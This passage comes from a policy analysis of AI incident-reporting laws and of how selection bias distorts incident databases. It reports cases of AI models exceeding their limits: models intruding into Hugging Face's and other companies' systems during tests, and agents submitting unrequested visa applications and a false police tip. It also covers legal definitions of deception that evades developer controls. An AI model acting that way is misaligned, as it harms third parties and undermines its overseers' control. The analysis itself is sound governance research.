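| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication |
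| US federal steps of October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately", according to a White House task force | Federal officials | No publication scheme announced with them |

Only some of these duties were in force in December 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Article 55 has applied to new models since August 2025. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 may already cover some AI built into products, but its present scope is uncertain because the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

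According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the EU AI Act defines an incident as serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so harm must already have happened. A provider of a high-risk system has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 to report any other serious incident.

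A voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay." Signatories promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this results in death or bodily injury
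- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law reserves for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it

Only the last part covers an event in which nobody has yet been harmed. New York's legislators adopted the same definition after dropping an earlier one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

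Most incidents in the public databases would fall outside all these state laws. For example, when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, nobody was injured and no model escaped its developer's control. The EU definition is wider because it includes breaches of fundamental rights, so it could cover a discriminatory recruitment system.

The AI laws also require harder judgements from companies than the crash order does. A carmaker can check whether an air bag deployed while its system was engaged, but an AI developer has to decide whether its model led to a death, or whether a deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it may prefer to conclude that neither happened. The more a reporting requirement depends on the company's judgement, the less an outsider can infer from the absence of a report.

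The federal steps cover more events but have less legal force. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer cites no statute or penalty behind this demand. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

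The next day, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the primary cause. The agencies also want reports of near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

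### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of the models' hacking abilities. The incident shows how the new reporting duties apply to a difficult case, because it affected another company but did not involve a product that customers were using.

The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page dates the incident to 11 July and lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer. According to the page, Hugging Face detected and contained the activity, so the organisation that stopped the harm was the victim. OpenAI also published an account of what its models had done.

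*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident and that California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

The wording of SB 53 makes California's conclusion easy to understand. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. AIID's summary mentions neither, and it describes nothing near the scale of a catastrophe. The deception provision doesn't require injury, and it is debatable whether a test of hacking ability was "designed to elicit" deception. But officials would also have needed to find that the models deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

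It is less clear how the notice to the EU fits the rules there. GovAI does not give the notice's date or contents, or say whether OpenAI sent it because of a legal duty, under the code of practice or as a courtesy. The notice shows that an authority knew about the incident, but not that OpenAI met a deadline. EU law also did not require an independent investigation, or require OpenAI to routinely share what it learned with other developers. GovAI says the voluntary investigations that followed produced some concrete lessons but were too limited to answer important questions.

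California's compulsory record leaves out the incident, but AIID's voluntary one had linked 12 reports to it by the time its editors' numbering passed 1,840.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic also made several disclosures about tests between July and October 2026. The AI Incident Database has three entries, each dated 30 July, about Claude models that got into real companies' systems during security evaluations run with the testing firm Irregular. That is probably the date of Anthropic's announcement. Each entry has 16 reports, which suggests that much of the coverage dealt with all three incidents together.

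In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had never been compromised.

Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. The police criticised what they called a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

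Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. It then took perhaps a week or two to tell the police. Under a deadline that runs from discovery, like California's 15 days, this would count as prompt, even though the police had spent more than two months with false information. NHTSA's order has the same weakness, because its five days start only when the company has notice of a crash. Reporting laws can therefore shorten the time between discovery and disclosure without requiring companies to discover failures sooner. Only a duty to monitor, such as the one in Article 72 of the EU AI Act, addresses the earlier delay.

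The incidents Anthropic disclosed would also have been harder for someone else to expose than the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face saw the intrusion in its own systems, but a police officer reading an online tip, or an official with an incomplete visa form, has much less reason to suspect that an AI system sent it. If Anthropic had not chosen to investigate and publish, these incidents might never have entered any database.

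It is hard to compare developers by the number of incidents on record, because a company that searches its test logs and publishes what it finds will appear to have more failures than one that doesn't look. NHTSA's crash files have the same problem, but NHTSA can at least warn users which kinds of company have better data.

### The dispute over wider duties

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably reveal serious failures. The public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, the developers' own announcements, the companies the agents had breached, and government testers. Several places already required reporting, but GovAI does not credit those requirements with revealing any of these incidents.

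The policy brief recommends that lawmakers extend reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases. Developers would have to keep specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. They would have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that they did so and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry.

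These changes would have brought the Hugging Face incident clearly within the rules. The case for including near misses is strong in principle, since waiting for somebody to die before collecting information defeats much of the purpose of collecting it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents.

Near misses are hard to define in practice. A company that runs a popular chatbot may block huge numbers of harmful answers every day, each of which could have hurt someone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that wider reporting duties burden both companies and authorities, particularly if officials have to read each report. It also cites the opposing argument that small incidents can add up to serious harm that nobody would notice from any one of them. The October federal guidance is a possible compromise, because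 it covers only near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an agent breaking its operator's controls.

Experience with crash reports suggests that the cost of a simple form is modest. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, or about $250 in staff time, and that all reports together take 19,208 hours a year, or about $2.4 million. The estimate under the previous version of the order was 31,319 hours, so the agency also reduced the time spent on reporting once it knew which reports it used.

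Reporting an AI incident properly would probably take much more work than reporting a crash. The crash form mostly covers facts about a single event on a road, whereas under the October guidance developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and analyse the root cause. A careful company should do much of this anyway, but a small developer may not have the staff.

Companies also have reason to keep some details confidential, since a report on how a model got past its safeguards could help someone else do the same. Developers have therefore preferred to share such information among themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but says details of how the companies use it are unclear. In *Information Sharing,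 Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind such work, similarly calls for timely information to reach "the right sets of actors".

Confidential reporting may be the best way to fix a vulnerability quickly, but it contributes nothing to public accountability. NHTSA's practice suggests that regulators can withhold some details and still publish most of a report. The agency lets companies request secrecy for three fields and releases nearly all the rest. An AI regulator could similarly publish the date, the parties, the harm and the repair while withholding the technical method.

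Legal exposure is harder to resolve. It already discourages companies from writing frank accounts of their failures, and Hoefer points out that regulators and prosecutors, as well as plaintiffs, could use such accounts. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and frank reports.

A safe harbour for honest reports would not have helped Cruise, because prosecutors charged the company over what it had left out of its report. Protecting all reports would have removed the main reason to correct the omission. A safe harbour can also weaken the compensation claims of people who were harmed, because the company's own report may be their best evidence in court. Lawmakers could limit this problem by protecting companies from regulatory fines but not from compensation claims, although companies would then have less reason to be frank.

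Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid system that would require reports of certain incidents, invite voluntary reports of others, and give the public an easy way to report. One set of minimum requirements would make the data comparable across industries, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine safety-critical industries, also considers how voluntary channels can work alongside mandatory thresholds. California already has a small version of this hybrid, since SB 53 requires a way for the public to report critical safety incidents.

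GovAI's proposal that regulators follow up on repairs would add the most to research on responses, because neither AIID's records nor NHTSA's crash files routinely show whether a repair worked. Officials would need to word their questions carefully. A European Commission reporting template has fields for when an incident began, was detected and ended, which would supply the discovery date that AIID lacks. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the Commission has not defined the end date. One company could enter the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped.

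## How far can the databases support conclusions about accountability?

Reporting laws cover few AI failures, so researchers who study accountability still rely mainly on databases compiled from press coverage. They can use these databases to show that a certain kind of response happens and to make some comparisons between similar cases. They can't use them to estimate how often organisations answer for AI failures in general, because how an organisation handles a failure affects whether it gets recorded.

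### How a failure gets lost

Suppose a Brazilian bank's chatbot gives customers the wrong deadline for disputing a charge. Several of them lose money, and the bank later corrects the chatbot and pays refunds. A researcher can count those refunds only if someone notices the failure, reports it publicly and submits it to a database, and editors and researchers then accept it, link the later news to it and code it correctly.

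Customers who miss the deadline may assume that they misread the rules. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that news-based databases favour acute, dramatic events over slow or diffuse harm. Some harm can't be seen in any single case. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to the people who most doubted the election result. No individual viewer could have detected that pattern.

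If customers do notice, the bank's response affects whether anyone else hears about the failure. Reporters may not cover it if the bank refunds everybody within days, but customers who are refused a refund have a reason to call a newspaper.

For an edited archive such as the AI Incident Database (AIID), somebody then has to submit the article. Paeth and colleagues thank 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports, an average of about 34 each. AIID runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. That probably increases coverage, but it also gives more weight to whatever interests the keenest submitters. Nearly all of AIID's material comes from English-language media, so a story that ran only in Brazilian newspapers would probably never reach the editors.

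Whether a database accepts a case depends on how it defines an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* quotes AIAAIC's definition, which begins "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". A failure that a bank repaired privately can't meet that definition, however much harm it did. A gradual failure doesn't fit well either, though AIAAIC might list it as a controversy.

When a system misinforms a thousand customers, editors also have to decide whether to record one incident or a thousand. One AIID entry covers an investigation into more than a dozen fatal Tesla crashes. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports often group such crashes without giving the details editors need to separate them.

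The first article about the bank will probably appear before the bank pays refunds. Unless somebody submits a later article, the record will describe the harm but not the remedy. The OECD's monitor has a four-day limit, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* uses a single article per entry, so the refunds are easy to miss there too.

Finally, a researcher has to label the record. AIID hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole archive. When the archive held just over 750 incidents, the scheme for types of harm covered 214 and the scheme for technical causes covered 188. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it. Coding rules can also produce a result by themselves, as when Mumtaz and colleagues counted how a failure came to light as evidence of compliance.

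### What selection does to a percentage

The effect of these filters is easy to calculate if one knows how strong they are. Suppose that a share r of all failures has some feature, such as a proper answer from the company. Failures with the feature enter the database at rate a, and failures without it enter at rate b. Then:

observed share = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

The fraction is the number of failures with the feature that enter the database, divided by the total number that enter. The table shows two invented examples, each starting with 10,000 failures.

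| | Company answers properly | Failure leads to a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| True share (r) | 50% | 5% |
| Failures with the feature | 5,000 | 500 |
| Rate at which they enter (a) | 1% | 20% |
| Records with the feature | 50 | 100 |
| Failures without the feature | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Rate at which they enter (b) | 10% | 1% |
| Records without the feature | 500 | 95 |
| Observed share | 50/550 = 9% | 100/195 = 51% |

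In the first example, companies deal properly with half of their failures, but a reader of the database would think that they almost never do. In the second, lawsuits are rare, but in the database they appear to follow half of failures.

The first result gets worse when companies respond after the linked articles are published. If that happened for 30 of the 50 well-handled failures, a researcher would find only 20 proper responses in 550 records, or under 4%.

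A larger database would not help. The formula can also be written with odds, meaning the number of cases with the feature divided by the number without it:

observed odds = true odds × (a / b)

The values of a and b affect the observed share only through their ratio. If AIID grew tenfold and the ratio stayed the same, the observed share would still be 9%. The margin of error would be narrower, but the estimate would still be wrong.

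Running the calculation backwards also shows how fragile a published result is. Mumtaz and colleagues found that organisations had detected 24 of 480 failures (5%) themselves. The next table shows what the true share would be under different assumptions about how much less likely self-detected failures were to enter AIID than failures that outsiders detected.

| Chance of entering AIID, compared with failures that outsiders detected | True share that organisations detected |
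|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| One-fifth | 21% |
| One-tenth | 34% |
| One-thirtieth | 61% |

The last row happens to match the 61.7% of incidents that automatic monitors caught in Microsoft's generative AI services, although Microsoft's log mostly covers a different kind of fault. A fault that a company finds and repairs before anyone outside notices could easily be 30 times less likely to appear in the press, so the 5% is compatible with widespread internal detection. Nobody appears to have measured a and b for any AI incident database.

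### What companies report about themselves

Surveys of executives do not rely on press reports. In one commissioned by IBM, the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The survey ran from 14 to 24 September (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*).

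According to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), nearly 2,600 executives (80% of those surveyed) said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. If each worked for a different organisation, these employers had more such incidents in one year than AIID has numbered worldwide since it began, which is fewer than 1,900.

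However, the two totals measure different things. IBM included agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions driven by AI and security breaches, whether or not they harmed anyone outside the company. The "reached the C-suite" criterion is also easy to meet, because the C-suite includes the chief information officer, who is responsible for handling computer problems.

Only 40% of the organisations with such an incident cited a change to their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist cautions that the others may have retrained staff, changed software or relied on existing controls. A company can also rewrite its policy without changing the faulty system. Neither the 40% figure nor AIID's handful of official statements therefore measures how often companies fix faulty systems, but the 40% figure does suggest that many companies react in ways that never reach the press.

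The survey also covers who answers for failures inside companies, which public records seldom reveal. Of the executives surveyed, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was responsible for bad outcomes from AI agents, the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, got only 17%. Companies may give the job to different people, so the other 83% may still have had someone in charge, but an outsider can't assume which office to ask.

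Executives also disagreed about legal liability. When asked who should be liable if an AI system causes significant harm, 20% said the deployer and the vendor should share liability proportionally, 14% said the vendor, and 19% wanted a regulatory framework that does not yet exist in adequate form. More than half (54%) admitted to gaps in their governance of AI used by suppliers and partners, where disputes between developers and deployers tend to arise.

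BSI, Britain's national standards body, reported similar figures that autumn. *Human by Design* (2026) repeats two results from BSI's earlier publication *The cost of AI failure*: 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and 38% had an AI governance programme. BSI polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors, but where it restates the 75%, it doesn't link the figure to that poll or define a failure. An "AI failure" could be anything from a data leak to a disappointing pilot project, so the 75% and IBM's 80% can't be treated as confirming each other.

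A better question for accountability is whether companies have a procedure for dealing with incidents. Mills (2026) reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* that 47% of the businesses in BSI's poll had a formal one. In BSI's 2025 poll, 29% had processes for managing AI incidents "in a timely fashion" (Infosecurity Magazine, *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*). Some of the increase may be real, but some may come from the earlier wording, which sounds more demanding.

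An organisation can have a procedure for AI incidents without having practised it. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had not run exercises in responding to AI incidents. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems.

IBM sells AI technology and consulting, BSI certifies companies against standards, and ISACA trains and certifies professionals, so all three benefit if executives worry about AI governance. This interest may have influenced which questions they asked and which answers they put in the headline, though it is no reason to think they invented their results. Executives also have reasons to present their companies as well run.

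Another IBM study suggests that many AI incidents may never become known outside the companies where they occur. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives in 33 countries and territories in early 2026. Their organisations had an average of 54 AI-related incidents in the previous year, according to People Matters. If each executive worked for a different organisation, the total would be about 108,000 incidents. A few companies with thousands of minor incidents could account for much of the average, and many of the incidents may have harmed nobody.

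Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported another large number in September 2026. According to the headline, AI companies were investigating the incidents, some of which involved government sites, but according to the article's summary, security researchers were. Neither explains what counted as an incident. The number could refer to successful intrusions, blocked attempts or automatic alerts, which differ enormously in seriousness. Without knowing which, we can't use it as a count of AI failures or compare it with the totals in the public databases.

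### Which conclusions hold up

One well-documented case is enough to show that something happens, even if the databases hold an unrepresentative selection of incidents. The Air Canada ruling proves that a tribunal can make a company pay for its chatbot's mistake. A single record can likewise prove that a company may repair a system without compensating the victims, or that a regulator may reopen a case after a faulty fix.

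Comparisons can also be informative if the same filters apply to both groups. Suppose that private schools deal properly with 50% of deepfake incidents and state schools with 20%, and that at both kinds of school a well-handled incident is one-tenth as likely as a badly handled one to enter the database. The database would show proper responses in 9.1% of private-school incidents and 2.4% of state-school incidents. Both figures are far too low, and the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about seven. But private schools still have the higher rate, and their odds of a proper response are still four times as high.

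This works only if a/b is the same for both groups. That is plausible for schools in one country that face the same kind of abuse in the same year. It is much less plausible for a police force and a social network, because reporters learn about their failures in different ways and the two organizations have different reasons to speak publicly.

The records also help researchers decide where to look next. AIID contains many incidents in which police used facial recognition, and editors had tagged almost none of them with a response. Researchers can use these incidents to identify departments to ask for policies, audits and disciplinary records, though they can't conclude from the missing tags that the police did nothing.

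Estimating a rate across all AI failures would require knowing how many failures there were and how those missing from the database differ from those in it. Neither the databases nor the executive surveys provide this information.

Ranking companies by their number of incidents is also unreliable. If a chatbot with 100 million users has 50 recorded incidents and one with a million users has five, the first has ten times as many incidents but only a tenth as many per user. Incidents per user are still not a fair comparison if journalists watch one company more closely or if one publishes its own failures. A ranking by response rate has the same problem, and it also favors companies that answer reporters' emails over those that fix problems quietly.

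Trends are misleading for a similar reason. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that a raw count mixes together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets recorded

If people use a kind of system twice as much, each use becomes a quarter less likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report the harm, the number of recorded incidents triples (2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3). A reader would think the system had become more dangerous, although it had become safer to use.

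The framework's case study shows how unstable such counts can be. Its team used a language model to search AIID for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. When the team estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of the 2025 total presumably comes from a few entries that each describe many people, one of which draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase is sixfold in incidents but at least five-thousandfold in estimated conversations, and part of either increase may only reflect better information.

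To correct for this, the team proposes estimating harm and use separately for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. They call the trend "escalating" if use and harm per use are both rising, and "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is falling. They recommend giving no answer when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100. They argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers as long as the bias stays the same over time. That is right in principle, but the bias in AIID's data on responses has changed, because the database changed its definition of a response in October 2026.

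Their way of wording questions would also help research on accountability. They specify who or what is at risk, what they are exposed to, which event to count and over what period. Instead of asking how often companies respond to AI failures, a researcher could ask how many American hospitals that used a particular diagnostic model changed its settings within a year of a published warning. That population is known, and somebody could contact every hospital in it.

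### The case for an imperfect record

People who run the databases accept most of these criticisms. Paeth and colleagues argue that missing facts have not stopped aviation or computer security from collecting incident reports and should not stop AI either. They add that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, because a company's logs may never have captured the relevant details, or someone may have destroyed them.

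The best argument for the databases is that many failures have no other organised public record. McGregor meant AIID to be one part of a network of incident records, but the rest of the network has not developed as hoped. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* argues that public databases can reveal failures that a provider's own monitoring would miss and put outside pressure on providers. Without AIID, someone studying the deepfakes at Westfield High School would first have to find dozens of scattered articles.

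This is a convincing reason to keep the databases and pay for more editors, but it doesn't make their percentages more accurate. A wrong percentage may be worse than none if a legislator relies on it.

AIID's purpose is also in tension with what accountability researchers want from it. McGregor wants AI to develop a "blameless safety culture" like aviation's, in which people report failures because they expect others to learn from them rather than punish anyone. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat need to know what went wrong technically, whereas accountability researchers need to know who was responsible, when they found out and whether they compensated the victims. Collecting more of that information could make companies even less willing to volunteer technical details.

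McGregor observes that governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than data that could make powerful companies liable, since most people see security reports as serving both companies and the public. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define a wide range of incident terms and set out a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.

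### Better records

Some improvements need no new law. Editors could give each action after an incident its own line, with a date, the name of whoever acted, the type of action and the evidence for it. AIID's scheme for technical causes already marks each label as "known" or "potential" and stores the passage of text behind it, and the same approach would suit responses. The Air Canada case might look like this:

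| Date | Who acted | Action | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Air Canada | Admitted to the customer that the chatbot had used misleading words | Acknowledgement, in private | Known |
| Not recorded | Air Canada | Promised to update the chatbot | Correction | Promised, not confirmed |
| 2024 | Civil Resolution Tribunal | Ordered the airline to pay | Accountability | Known |
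| 2024 | Air Canada | Said that it would comply | Redress | Promised, not confirmed |

A researcher could see that an outside actor had forced the payment, and that press coverage confirms neither the payment nor the update. The labels in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* don't show whether a response was forced or whether it was confirmed.

An editor could also see from the two unconfirmed lines what to check later. Checking all 1,800 incidents, with three checks each at half an hour per check, would take 2,700 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A random sample of 200 incidents would take 300 hours and be enough to estimate reasonably well how often the press record misses a later repair.

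Standard forms would make records easier to combine. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes guidelines for monitoring and a template for reports. It also recommends that organisations keep both technical logs and organisational information, such as who approved a system and how staff were supposed to escalate problems. The organisational information could show whose job it was to act.

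However, follow-up fields and better labels would address only the last two filters. They would give a fuller account of the failures already in a database but would not add the ones that companies settled quietly. To find those, researchers need a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as regulators' files.

Researchers could measure the selection effect directly using American crash reports. They could check which of the crashes that companies reported to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, also appear in AIID. Doing this separately for crashes that led to a recall and those that didn't would give measured values for a and b instead of guesses, at least for one kind of AI system. The reports have their own biases, and the ratio for cars might be quite different from the ratio for chatbots, but researchers could repeat the exercise wherever a regulator publishes its files.
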